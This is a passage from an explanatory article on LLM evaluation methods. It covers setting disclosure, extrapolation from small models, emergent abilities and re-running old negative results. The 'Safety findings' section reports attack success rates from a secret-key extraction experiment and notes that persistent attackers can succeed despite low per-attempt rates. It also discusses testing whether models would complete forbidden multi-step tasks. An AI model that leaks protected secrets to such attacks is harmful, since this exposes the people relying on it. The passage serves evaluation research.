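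Suppose rerunning the 24 cut-off questions produces 10 right answers, and a person finds 14 right answers among the 20 that the script couldn't read. The score is now 114 out of 200, or 57%. Leaving out the refusals raises it to 62%. The paper should report both figures. Someone who wants to use the model for this work should look at the 57%, because a refusal doesn't help them, while the 62% is closer to what the model can do.

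Yes-or-no tests need particular care. If the script treats every answer except "yes" as "no", it records a refusal to examine a piece of code as a verdict that the code is safe. The model then appears to miss vulnerabilities that it never assessed.

*FrontierOR* (2026) tested how well twelve models write programs for large optimisation problems, such as those in logistics. It separately reported how many programs ran and how good their solutions were. The leading models' programs ran 98% to 99% of the time, and no model fell below 80%. On one measure of solution quality, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.39 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.04. Since most of Llama's programs ran, its low score must be due mostly to the algorithms it wrote rather than to crashes.

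### What papers report about their settings

Readers can seldom check the settings, versions or tools used for each model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full texts in their audit for each setting and counted only the papers to which that setting applied.

| Setting or detail | Full texts that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
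| Date of the test | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

Abstracts give even less detail, and only 2.2% of those on reasoning-capable models state the reasoning mode. Medical papers give the test date more often (28%) than coding papers (5%). The share of papers with complete reporting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to only 3.0% in 2026.

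A team may have used reasoning without mentioning it in its paper, so these figures don't show how many teams used weak settings. A paper also passes if it describes a poor prompt or states that reasoning was off, so disclosure doesn't mean that the settings were good. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their method can't judge the quality of a prompt, and they didn't track which models were used to mark answers.

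Papers in leading medical journals do better on some points. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review by Ko and colleagues of 159 such papers, of which 96.9% gave the model version, 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. In *Chasing Shadows*, 53 of 72 security papers identified their models too vaguely throughout, another nine did so in part, and none discussed the problem. The results on model versions probably differ because *Chasing Shadows* requires the exact snapshot and, for open-weight models, the quantization level.

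### From 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much poor settings could lower a score if they all occurred together. Their example uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. They start from a published score for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, which fixed 80.8% of the bugs on the first attempt, averaged over 25 trials. They then apply nine downgrades, multiplying the score by a fraction for each one. The product of these fractions is about 0.12, which lowers the score to 9.9%.

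They give details for four of the downgrades. The last column below is the running product.

| Downgrade | Change of model in the same step | Fraction kept | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 | 0.90 | 72.7% |
| Tier | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 64.0% |
| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 33.9% |
| Tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 0.69 | 23.4% |

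The other five steps together take the score from 23.4% to 9.9%, so each keeps about 84% on average.

The 9.9% figure is an estimate, not a score from a model run. Only the first three fractions come from scores on the benchmark, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the other six from the closest published comparisons. Even the three measured steps don't isolate the effect of a setting, because each one also moves to an older model. By the fourth step, the comparison is between Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o, which came out almost two years earlier. Much of the fall to 23.4% could be due to the models alone, but these figures can't show how much.

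Multiplying the fractions also assumes that each setting has the same effect whatever the others are. That is unlikely for software repair, where a better scaffold does little for a model that can't run any code. Gringras and Salahshoor offer an alternative in which each setting caps performance and only the lowest cap counts. With nine settings at 95% each, this gives 95%, while multiplication gives 63%.

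The 9.9% is useful only as an illustration of how losses could add up. Measuring the effect of the settings would require using Opus 4.6 throughout and changing only the settings. Changing the nine on-off settings one at a time would take ten benchmark runs, including the starting point, and testing every combination would take 512. Some evidence suggests that the effect is large. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on certain agent tasks.

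### One name, three results

The hate-speech experiment in *Chasing Shadows* kept the prompt fixed while changing the model. It repeated a published method that asks a model a series of questions about a tweet before asking for a verdict. The tweets were about COVID-19 vaccines, the attack on the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

| Version tested | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
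| GPT-4, June 2023 | 82.05% | 87.07% | 88.70% |
| GPT-4 preview, January 2024 | 41.03% | 95.52% | 77.16% |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 61.54% | 88.07% | 82.45% |

The three differ more than their accuracy scores suggest. The figures imply that 37.5% of the tweets were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would be 62.5% accurate, only 15 percentage points below the January 2024 preview.

Evertz and colleagues found from the outputs that the snapshots seemed to apply different definitions of hate. In one tweet, labelled hateful in the data, the writer swears at an unvaccinated person. The June 2023 snapshot classed it as hate against a group. GPT-4.1 identified the insult but classed the tweet as merely toxic because it didn't incite violence or hatred. Defining hate in the prompt might well have changed that verdict. GPT-4.1's lower recall is therefore good evidence that a prompt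 written for one version can fail on the next, but weak evidence that GPT-4.1 is worse at understanding tweets.

Open-weight models can change under the same name too. Microsoft updated Phi-3 mini in June 2024, and the model's scores rose considerably. Microsoft published results for both versions and identified the relevant files, so a researcher can state which version a study used.

### One attempt or many

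Most benchmark scores give the average result of a single attempt. A score of 20% can mean that the model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any try. If the tries are independent, its chance of solving a given problem at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The same score can also mean that the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case ten tries still give 20%. Researchers can only tell these cases apart by running each problem more than once.

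Fowler and colleagues ran every question ten times on every model. Their reliability figures imply that, on average, about one run in twelve differed from the model's usual result on that question. They then estimated how well the 21 models could do together under increasingly favourable rules.

| Rule | Average score | Reported cut in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | |
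| Best model for each question, chosen in advance | 88.8% | 54% |
| One answer from every model, with a perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% |
| Ten answers from every model, with a perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% |

The 82% in the paper's subtitle, which says that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance", is a reduction in errors. The average score rises by 12.8 points. Calculating the reduction from the average scores gives 73%. The 82% is higher because it averages the percentage reductions from 16 benchmarks. Going from 97.4% to 100% on an easy Python test counts as a 100% reduction, while a gain of 33 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard test of agents, counts as 56%.

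The perfect judge is a bigger problem. It is assumed to recognise every right answer and cost nothing, and Fowler and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations. With one answer from each model, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reaches 100%. But GPQA usually offers four options per question, so 21 people guessing at random would score about 99.8% with a perfect judge, almost as high as the models.

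The last rule also needs 210 answers per question and costs about 55 times as much as the best single model. All eleven researchers list an affiliation with Martian, which builds software for choosing between models, so they have an interest in large gains from combining models.

Whether this kind of selection is fair depends on whether the user can recognise a success. An attacker can try an exploit and see whether it works, and a mathematician can run a proof through a checking program. If they need only one success, it is reasonable to count many attempts, and a claim that LLMs "cannot" do the task should hold even when many attempts are allowed. A patient with a medical question has no such way to check the answers, so the single-attempt average reflects their situation much better. For most studies, it is sensible to report both the single-attempt score and the share of questions solved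 at least once in a stated number of tries.

### A minimum set of pilot checks

A pilot on about 50 practice questions catches most of the gross errors, and for short questions it costs little. The team should do at least the following for each model:

1. Record the exact model identifier that the interface returns, the date and the hosting company. For an open-weight model, record the file version and quantization level too.
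2. Send ten very easy questions through the whole pipeline. If a flagship misses more than one, look for a bug first.
3. Put one code word at the start of the longest input and another at the end, and ask the model to repeat both.
4. Check the stop reason for every answer. If any answer hit the output limit, double the limit and try again.
5. Read every answer that the script marked wrong or couldn't interpret, and a few that it marked right.
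6. Repeat the questions with reasoning at its highest setting, with any tools the conclusion allows, and with a second prompt, changing one thing at a time.
7. Ask each question five times and note how often the result changes.

If the sixth check finds a better configuration, the team can use it in the main run or limit the conclusion to the weaker one. Comparing results question by question helps with so small a sample. If six questions go from wrong to right and none go the other way, the odds of a split that lopsided by chance are about 3%. (Working out how much of a difference between an old study and a new one comes from settings takes a more careful design.)

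Fifty questions are too few to rule out rarer faults. Even if no answers are cut off in the pilot, the true cut-off rate could still be almost 6%, so the team should keep counting cut-offs, unreadable answers and refusals during the main run.

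## When results from small models carry over to large ones

The one good argument for generalising a small model's failure to all LLMs is that the failure comes from how all LLMs work, so a larger model would fail too. If that is true, generalising from an 8-billion-parameter model is as safe as concluding from a small magnet that large ones also have two poles. But low scores alone don't support this claim about the cause.

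### The argument of the "Semantic Trap"

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make this argument about vulnerability detection in *The Semantic Trap*. They studied fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on one task, and suspected that this training teaches a shortcut. Code that copies memory or handles network traffic has flaws more often than other code. A model can therefore score well by recognising what a function is for, without finding any flaw in it.

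Huang and colleagues merged three public datasets and built two tests from the same pool of about 24,750 vulnerable C and C++ functions. The safe examples are unrelated functions in one test and patched versions of the vulnerable functions in the other. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on each kind of data. The results for Qwen3-8B, when trained to give answers without explanations, show the pattern.

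| Safe code in training | Safe code in the test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.4% | 22.8% |
| Unrelated | Patched | 97.5% | 94.4% |
| Patched | Patched | 72.4% | 62.5% |

The model separates vulnerable code from unrelated code fairly well, but it also flags nearly all the patched code. Training on patched code helps only a little. In one example, a PostgreSQL function lacked one line that reduces a counter inside a loop. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B flagged the function as vulnerable both with and without that line.

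From results like these, the paper gets to a conclusion about larger models in four steps.

| Premise | Evidence in the paper | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The five models can barely tell vulnerable code from its patch | Accuracy of 52% to 58% when trained and tested on patched code | The same test on pairs with checked labels |
| They go by what the code is for | False alarms on patches; lower scores after harmless edits | Adding and removing flaws while keeping the function's purpose |
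| The cause is the architecture or the training method | No direct measurement | The same data with a different architecture or training method |
| More parameters won't help | A citation; no model above 8 billion parameters | The same training on several sizes of one family |

The first premise is well supported for these models. About 56% of the functions in the patched-code dataset are vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would be about as accurate as the five models.

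The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Qwen3-8B, trained on unrelated code, flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions in one test and 97% in the other, although both tests draw on the same pool. The two test sets presumably differ, and some of the functions in the second may have been in the model's training data. If so, the model may have flagged many patched functions because they looked almost identical to vulnerable ones it had memorised.

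Huang and colleagues also made harmless edits to the code, such as renaming parameters or adding comments. A model that understood the flaws should have ignored these edits. On the test with unrelated safe code, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at detecting one type of flaw, out-of-bounds reads, fell from 78% to 74%. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy on null-pointer errors fell from 82% to 75%. Both models kept most of their ability despite these losses, so they had learned something that doesn't depend on parameter names.

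Qwen2.5-Coder answered "vulnerable" less often on patched code, which makes its drop there look more dramatic. Its recall on use-after-free flaws fell from 97% to 73%, but its false alarms also fell, from 89% to 66%, and its accuracy hardly changed.

### From 8 billion parameters to all sizes

The conclusion about larger models depends on the third and fourth premises, which have the least support. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Huang and colleagues suggest that the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs, suits text better than programs because text is a sequence, while a program is a network of branches and data flows. They expect that without a significant change in architecture, "larger models will tend to have similar results".

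The paper supports this with an analysis of how closely each patch resembles the original code. Qwen3-8B's F1 score rose from 0.49 on the most similar pairs to 0.64 on the least similar. But any detector, including a human reviewer, would probably find a one-line change harder to spot than a rewrite, so the pattern is weak evidence about transformers in particular.

A later revision weakens this evidence further. It reports that the correlation between similarity and correct answers was below 0.1 for all five models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For models trained to explain their reasoning, the correlation was not statistically significant, though Huang and colleagues caution that these models may have scored too low for any relation to show. They still conclude that a higher parameter count is "unlikely to resolve this intrinsic limitation", and now cite a 2025 paper by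 Weissberg and colleagues in support.

The revision also sorts the models' mistakes into eight types and finds a similar mix in all five models. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of limits inherent in current LLMs. But all five models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the similarity could equally reflect the limits of models that size. A single LLM also sorted all the mistakes, which may have made the mixes look more alike than they are.

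Huang and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources for larger models. They could still have tested the effect of size by replacing some of their five models with other sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. They also had access to a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, which they name as an example of the LLMs that wrote the explanations used in training. For that task, it was given the correct label, the type of flaw and the developer's note. They report no score for GPT-5.4 without those hints, though a few hundred pairs would have been enough for a useful first estimate.

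Larger models might well do badly on this test, but for a different reason. Huang and colleagues say only that more than half of the labels in each source dataset are correct, and a more capable model can't make up for wrong labels. The models also see each function on its own, and earlier experiments suggest this can hide differences between strong and weak models.

Even if the paper is right about parameter count, future LLMs won't necessarily fail. The revision says that a significant change in architecture or training could solve the problem, and developers often change their training methods. Citing the paper as proof that "LLMs can't understand vulnerabilities" leaves out this exception. The finding is still useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter detector, because it shows that a detector can score well against unrelated code and still raise many false alarms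 on patched code.

### Why a flat series can mislead

Testing several model sizes helps only if some of the models are strong enough to show an effect. Three small models can all score close to zero on a task that a larger one would pass easily.

A common way to describe how scores rise with ability is the logistic curve:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the task's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model succeeds half the time. The steepness, a, determines how quickly the success rate rises with capability around that point. The curve is steeper when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard than when it mixes easy and hard ones. Epoch AI uses this formula for its capabilities index.

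The following numbers are invented. Suppose a is 0.15 and D is 150.

| Capability | Success rate | Score on a yes-or-no test |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.5% | 50.3% |
| 120 | 1.1% | 50.5% |
| 125 | 2.3% | 51.1% |
| 165 | 90% | 95.2% |

The last column assumes that a model guesses whenever it can't solve a question. The success rate on open questions roughly doubles with each step up in capability, but with 50 questions, the three weaker models would solve only about 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1 on average. A team could easily observe 0, 0 and 1 correct answers and conclude that capability makes no difference. It takes about 700 questions per model to reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.5% from one of 2.3%.

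A flat series doesn't show that success is close, either. If D were 200, all three weak models would score almost zero, and the model at 165 would succeed only 0.5% of the time. The small models' results on 50 questions would fit both curves, and also a task that no model can ever do.

Epoch AI's table contains a real case involving OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

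| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 115.6 | 82% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 125.6 | not listed | 4% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.7 | 92% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128.1 | not listed | 10% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 129.1 | not listed | 6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | not listed | 38% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 149.6 | not listed | 91% |

Llama 3.1 8B and 70B score 3% and 4% on the competition problems. A logistic curve through those two points predicts a score of about 8% for GPT-5, which actually scored 91%. A curve through the scores of the 8B and 405B models predicts about 50%. A curve through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 predicts 97%, which is close to the real score because GPT-4.5's score had already started to rise.

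These examples are only illustrations, since two points are too few to fit a curve and the comparison is partly circular because Epoch calculates the capability scores from these benchmarks, among others. But they show how little we can infer about a much stronger model from two scores near zero. Epoch also warns that individual models can score well above or below the curve.

Models differ in more than parameter count. The November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o scored 6% on the competition problems. A month later, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which scored 73% at medium effort. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40% with reasoning off and 69% with it on, with no change in size. Testing larger and larger models without reasoning would not have predicted either jump.

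### What five failures show

Huang and colleagues tested five models, and all five failed. Even if the five had been drawn at random from a large population of models, this result would be compatible with nearly half of that population being able to do the task. If a share p of the population can do it, the chance that all five fail is (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 45%.

The bound shrinks slowly as the number of models tested grows. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring it below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%. Very few studies test 59 models, and even 59 failures would not rule out a few successes among other models.

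The models tested in a study are usually weaker evidence about all LLMs than a random sample would be, because researchers don't choose them at random. All five models in *The Semantic Trap* have between 6.7 and 8 billion parameters. If larger models behave differently, testing more small ones can't reveal it.

The models are also not independent. Two of the five are from the Qwen family and two are from DeepSeek. If models from the same family always succeeded or failed together, the study would effectively have a sample of three, and the bound would rise to 63%. If all models of this size behaved alike, the sample would effectively be one and the bound 95%.

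Models from different companies also have a lot in common. They learn from much of the same public text and use similar architectures, and developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. In this study, all five also went through the same fine-tuning recipe, which could have lowered every score if it was poor.

Random sampling would be the wrong way to test whether any model can do a task, because a random sample from a public model library would be mostly small or outdated models.

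### Research on predicting large models from small ones

Extrapolating from small models can work very well. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that models' error in predicting the next fragment of text fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. Developers have since used such curves to plan large, expensive models from small experiments.

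Scaling curves describe errors in predicting text, but most users care whether a model can do a particular job. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to connect the two using public models. They summarised each model's benchmark scores as a few underlying abilities and used those to predict its performance on harder tasks. Many abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed an S-shaped curve that they could predict from weaker models.

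In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data on how well results from small models predict the performance of large ones on specific tasks. They found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Evaluators therefore have to check whether a new task follows a predictable trend.

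#### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They listed many tasks on which models scored close to chance up to a certain scale and then improved sharply.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right with the same probability, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. (The numbers are invented.)

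| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's skill at each step improves steadily, but its score on whole problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Partial credit would have shown the progress much earlier.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A user who needs a complete, correct answer gets nothing useful from the weaker models and then a useful result from a stronger one. Partial scores are more informative for forecasting, so a team that tests small models should record how far each attempt got, even if its headline result counts only complete successes.

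#### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and described eleven of them in *Inverse Scaling*. In some, a model has to follow an instruction that conflicts with text it has memorised. A larger model has memorised the text better, so it is more likely to repeat it instead of following the instruction.

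These trends can also reverse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues later tested larger models on the same eleven tasks from the contest. Only four tasks still showed a steady decline. On six others, performance fell at first and then recovered in the largest models. Extending the downward trend on those six would have given the wrong direction as well as the wrong size of change.

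Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, they built tasks on which models became less accurate when they reasoned for longer. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details, while OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions but relied too heavily on familiar ways of framing a problem. The result shows that a setting that helps on most benchmarks can lower the score on a particular one, but not that longer reasoning usually hurts, since the researchers designed the tasks to expose such failures.

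### Safety findings

Assuming that safety results carry over is especially risky, because a model's resistance to attacks depends heavily on how its developer trained it to handle them. Results varied widely between models in the secret-key experiment in *Chasing Shadows*, which used about 1,000 attacks on each model. The figures below for open-weight models are for uncompressed versions. Where an open-weight model has two figures, the team ran it in two software set-ups.

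| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 18.2% and 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% and 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, two snapshots | 4.6% and 16.1% |
| GPT-4, two snapshots | 9.6% and 8.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three snapshots | 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.3% |
| GPT-4o, three snapshots | 1.0%, 0.1% and 0.2% |

A team that tested only Llama 3.1 8B might report that "LLMs" reveal the secret in about one in five attacks. That is about 21 times the rate for GPT-4o's May 2024 snapshot and roughly 200 times the rate for its August 2024 snapshot. The second ratio is very uncertain because only one of 1,000 attacks (0.1%) succeeded against the August snapshot.

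Stronger models were not always safer in this experiment. Llama 3.1 8B is much more capable than Llama 2 7B, with an ECI of 115.6 against 98.4, but it gave up the secret more often. GPT-4 also gave it up more often than Llama 2 7B in one of the two software set-ups. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of size, because the GPT models differ from the Llama models in training and in the safeguards around them as well.

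Compression and software can matter more than the choice of model. Copies of CodeLlama compressed to four bits per parameter revealed the secret in 15% of attacks with one software set-up and 58% with the other. The team describes its case studies as illustrations of what can go wrong and warns against treating them as estimates of general effect sizes.

Every model in the table revealed the secret at least once, so results from the small models correctly suggested that larger models could leak it too. They were a poor guide to how often this would happen. Even a low rate may offer little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

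Small models can also make a risk look smaller than it is. For example, a team might test whether models will carry out a forbidden task that takes twenty steps. A small model that loses track after three steps will never complete it, and the team may record this as good behaviour. A larger model that is equally willing might complete it. The team can check for this by giving each model a harmless task of the same length. If a model can't complete that one either, the team can't tell from the test whether it would refuse the forbidden one.

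### Evidence that justifies extrapolation

A trend is good evidence about larger models if it covers a wide range of capability and scores have clearly risen above the test's floor. The models should take the same test in comparable configurations, and they should come from more than one family if the claim covers more than one. A simple check is to leave out the strongest model, predict its score from the others, and compare the prediction with the actual score. If the prediction is wrong, there is little reason to trust the trend for stronger models. If it is close, a modest extension is reasonable, though a prediction for a model far beyond the tested range is still a guess.

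A tested mechanism can justify a broader claim than a trend can. To test one, researchers need to change the suspected cause and show, at several model sizes, that the failure changes with it. For *The Semantic Trap*, a team could test models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, with and without information about how data moves through each function. If the information improved all three by a similar amount, and the largest did no better than the smallest without it, the explanation that architecture causes the failure would look much stronger. If the largest model did well without the information, that explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

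Liu and Gao's prediction about false assurances is a good example because it could have turned out wrong, though their evidence still comes from particular models. An explanation that researchers add after seeing the scores, and never test, doesn't make the result any more general.

A proof can cover models that don't exist yet, as long as its assumptions hold. Suppose two programs contain the same function, but a helper elsewhere in the program makes it safe in only one of them. A detector that sees only the function can't tell the two cases apart, so it can't reliably get both right. This limit applies to a 7-billion-parameter model, any future model and a human expert, but it no longer applies once the detector can read the rest of the program.

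Proofs about transformers have similar limits. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) discusses simple problems, such as checking whether two points in a network are connected, that standard transformers provably can't solve in general if they have to answer immediately. Some of these proofs depend on widely believed but unproven mathematical assumptions. The paper shows that transformers can solve a much larger class of problems if they can first write enough intermediate steps. A result that holds for every transformer with reasoning off may therefore not hold when reasoning is on.

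## Re-running an old result on current models

Most old negative results come without a reliable trend or a tested mechanism, so someone has to repeat the test to find out whether they still hold. A new model may well score higher if the team also changes the prompt, tools and scoring script. The higher score would show that the task is possible, but not whether the old failure came from the model or from how researchers tested it.

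### The procedure

The team starts by recovering the original questions, prompts, worked examples, sampling settings, number of attempts and scoring code. Some details are usually missing, and only seven of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit identified a model as precisely as a dated snapshot does. If the authors can't supply the missing parts, the team can reconstruct them and check the reconstruction in the next step.

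The first step is to re-run the original model and compare its score with the published one. This checks the test itself, so if the company has withdrawn the model, the closest available snapshot or another model from the same paper will do. If the published score is 35% and the re-run gives 50%, the team should find out why before testing newer models.

Even a recent score may not replicate. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether LLMs can apply rules that have chains of exceptions. Early versions of the paper reported that GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, got 7 of 11 such scenarios right. Six weeks later, several of the frontier models' scores did not replicate with the same prompt and software, and GPT-5.4 got all 74 scenarios in the full set right. The paper attributes the instability to model updates and prompt settings. But the original score was also imprecise, since 7 out of 11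 is compatible with a true rate from 31% to 89%.

Next, the team runs current models, keeping everything else unchanged as far as the models allow. Some current models reject the old temperature setting, which controls how much answers vary, and others don't follow the old answer format. The team should record each forced change. Testing several generations also helps show whether scores rose gradually or all at once. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) tests three frontier models from each of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025.

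The team changes the configuration only after running the original test on current models. A re-run of a medical test shows why the order matters. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers asked OpenAI's health chatbot how urgently patients in 60 written cases needed care. The headline result was that the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six frontier models, given the same 60 cases word for word, chose an acceptable level of care 81.8% of the time. When the researchers then let the models answer in ordinary prose, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.7% on cases with test results or other objective findings, and from 76.9% to 72.6% on cases with symptoms only.

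The re-run used only the plain version of each case. On those versions, ChatGPT Health had underestimated one emergency out of four, so the fair comparison is with 25% rather than the 51.6%, which pools 16 versions of each case, some with added details such as a relative playing down the symptoms. Four cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

A full re-run after every release would be wasteful. Iacono suggests choosing in advance a small "sentinel" set of difficult items, borderline cases and important kinds of failure, and running only that set on each major successor. Because the set is deliberately unrepresentative, its score can't be used to estimate the score on the whole test. Nobody has yet checked whether such sets predict the outcome of full re-runs. Iacono also wants authors to leave the original analysis intact and publish the update as a dated supplement, whatever the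 result.

### Separating the model from the settings

In this invented example, a 2023 study gave a model 200 questions with a bare prompt and a short output limit, and the model scored 20%. A team now runs the old model and a new one, each with the old settings and with better ones.

| | Old settings | New settings | Gain from settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| New model | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
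| Gain from model | 25 points | 50 points | |

The total gain is 60 points. The new model alone adds 25, and the new settings alone add 10. The remaining 25 points are the interaction, which appears only when the team changes both:

80 − 45 − 30 + 20 = 25

The new model benefits much more from the better settings than the old one, perhaps because it can use the extra room to reason. The effect of changing the model therefore depends on the settings, and is 25 points with the old ones and 50 with the new ones. A paper that compares only the 20% with the 80% and credits the new model with all 60 points overstates the model's effect with either settings.

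The interaction is also the least certain number, because it combines the errors of four scores. With 200 questions, its margin of error is about 12 points either way, or somewhat less if the same questions tend to be hard in every cell.

Sometimes the team can't run every combination of model and settings. If the old model is gone, the team can measure how the settings affect the new model but can't separate the other causes of the change in results. If the new setting is a reasoning mode that the old model never had, reasoning is part of what changed between the models, and the team can still run the new model with reasoning off.

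Rerunning an old test only in its original form can make a failure look permanent. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) now includes results for GPT-6 Sol on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. Most of the model's scores are close to 0 with two of the prompt formats and close to 1 with two others. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same split, and its scores with the failing formats are almost identical to GPT-6 Sol's. Two models from different companies are unlikely to fail so similarly because they lack ability, so the cause is more likely the prompt or the scoring.

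### Answers the new model may have seen

When a current model passes a test that older models failed, the main threat to the new result is leakage, because the test has been public for years and may be in the model's training data. If the current model still fails, the possibility of leakage strengthens the negative result, since the model may have seen the answers.

The best check is to write new questions after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. The new questions should follow the original recipe so that they are about as hard as the old ones. The team should then run both models on both sets, as in this invented example.

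| | Published questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| New model | 85% | 66% | 19 points |

The old model predates both sets, so its drop of 4 points suggests that the new questions are slightly harder. The other 15 points of the new model's drop may come from its having memorized some of the old questions. The fairest measure of progress is then the scores on the new questions, 66% against 36%, which is a gain of 30 points instead of 45. With 200 questions in each set, the margin of error on the 15 points is about 13, so a small test can easily miss a real effect or show one that isn't there. The comparison also fails if the old model scores close to zero, because its score then has little room to drop.

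Altering the published questions is quicker. The team can change names, numbers or the order of the options and see whether the score drops. But some alterations make a question harder even for someone who has never seen it, so a drop after a heavy alteration is weak evidence of memorisation.

A model with web search can look up a published answer even if its training data end before the test came out. A team that turns search on as part of the "new settings" could mistake looked-up answers for better elicitation. To avoid this, the team can block the pages that contain the test, or use search only with the new questions.

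### The claim that LLMs cannot plan

In planning research, a program gets a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Software can check every step, so nobody can dispute whether an answer is right. Researchers at Arizona State University released the PlanBench test in 2022 and kept running new models on the same 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks. "Mystery Blocksworld" contains the same problems with the names replaced, so they no longer suggest blocks or stacking.

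*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported results for ten ordinary LLMs and for OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which had been out for a week. The best of the ten, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the standard problems, but none of the ten reached 5% on the Mystery version. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones.

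A team that tested only o1-mini, the cheaper reasoning model, would have missed most of this change. On the standard problems, o1-mini scored 56.6%, below Llama 3.1 405B.

The ten ordinary models also provide a real two-by-two table, though its two models came out only months apart. Llama 3 70B solved 13% of the standard problems with one worked example in the prompt and 34% without it. Llama 3.1 405B solved 47% with the example and 63% without it. The example lowered both scores, the weaker model's by more, so the interaction is about −6 points. Anyone who tested only with the example, assuming that it always helps, would have underestimated both models.

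Valmeekam and colleagues worried that o1-preview had seen Mystery Blocksworld in training, so they replaced the names again with random strings. The model's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%. But they also changed the prompt from ordinary English to a formal planning language, so the drop could come from memorization of the earlier version, the new format or the random names. The 37.3% is still far above the zeroes they report for earlier models.

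They had good reasons not to declare the problem solved. On 110 larger problems, o1-preview solved only 24%. When they made 100 problems impossible, it correctly labelled 27 as impossible and produced a complete plan, which could not work, for 54. It also cost $42 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. A follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), got better results by pairing the o1 models with a program that checks their plans. Any plan the combined system accepts is guaranteed to be correct.

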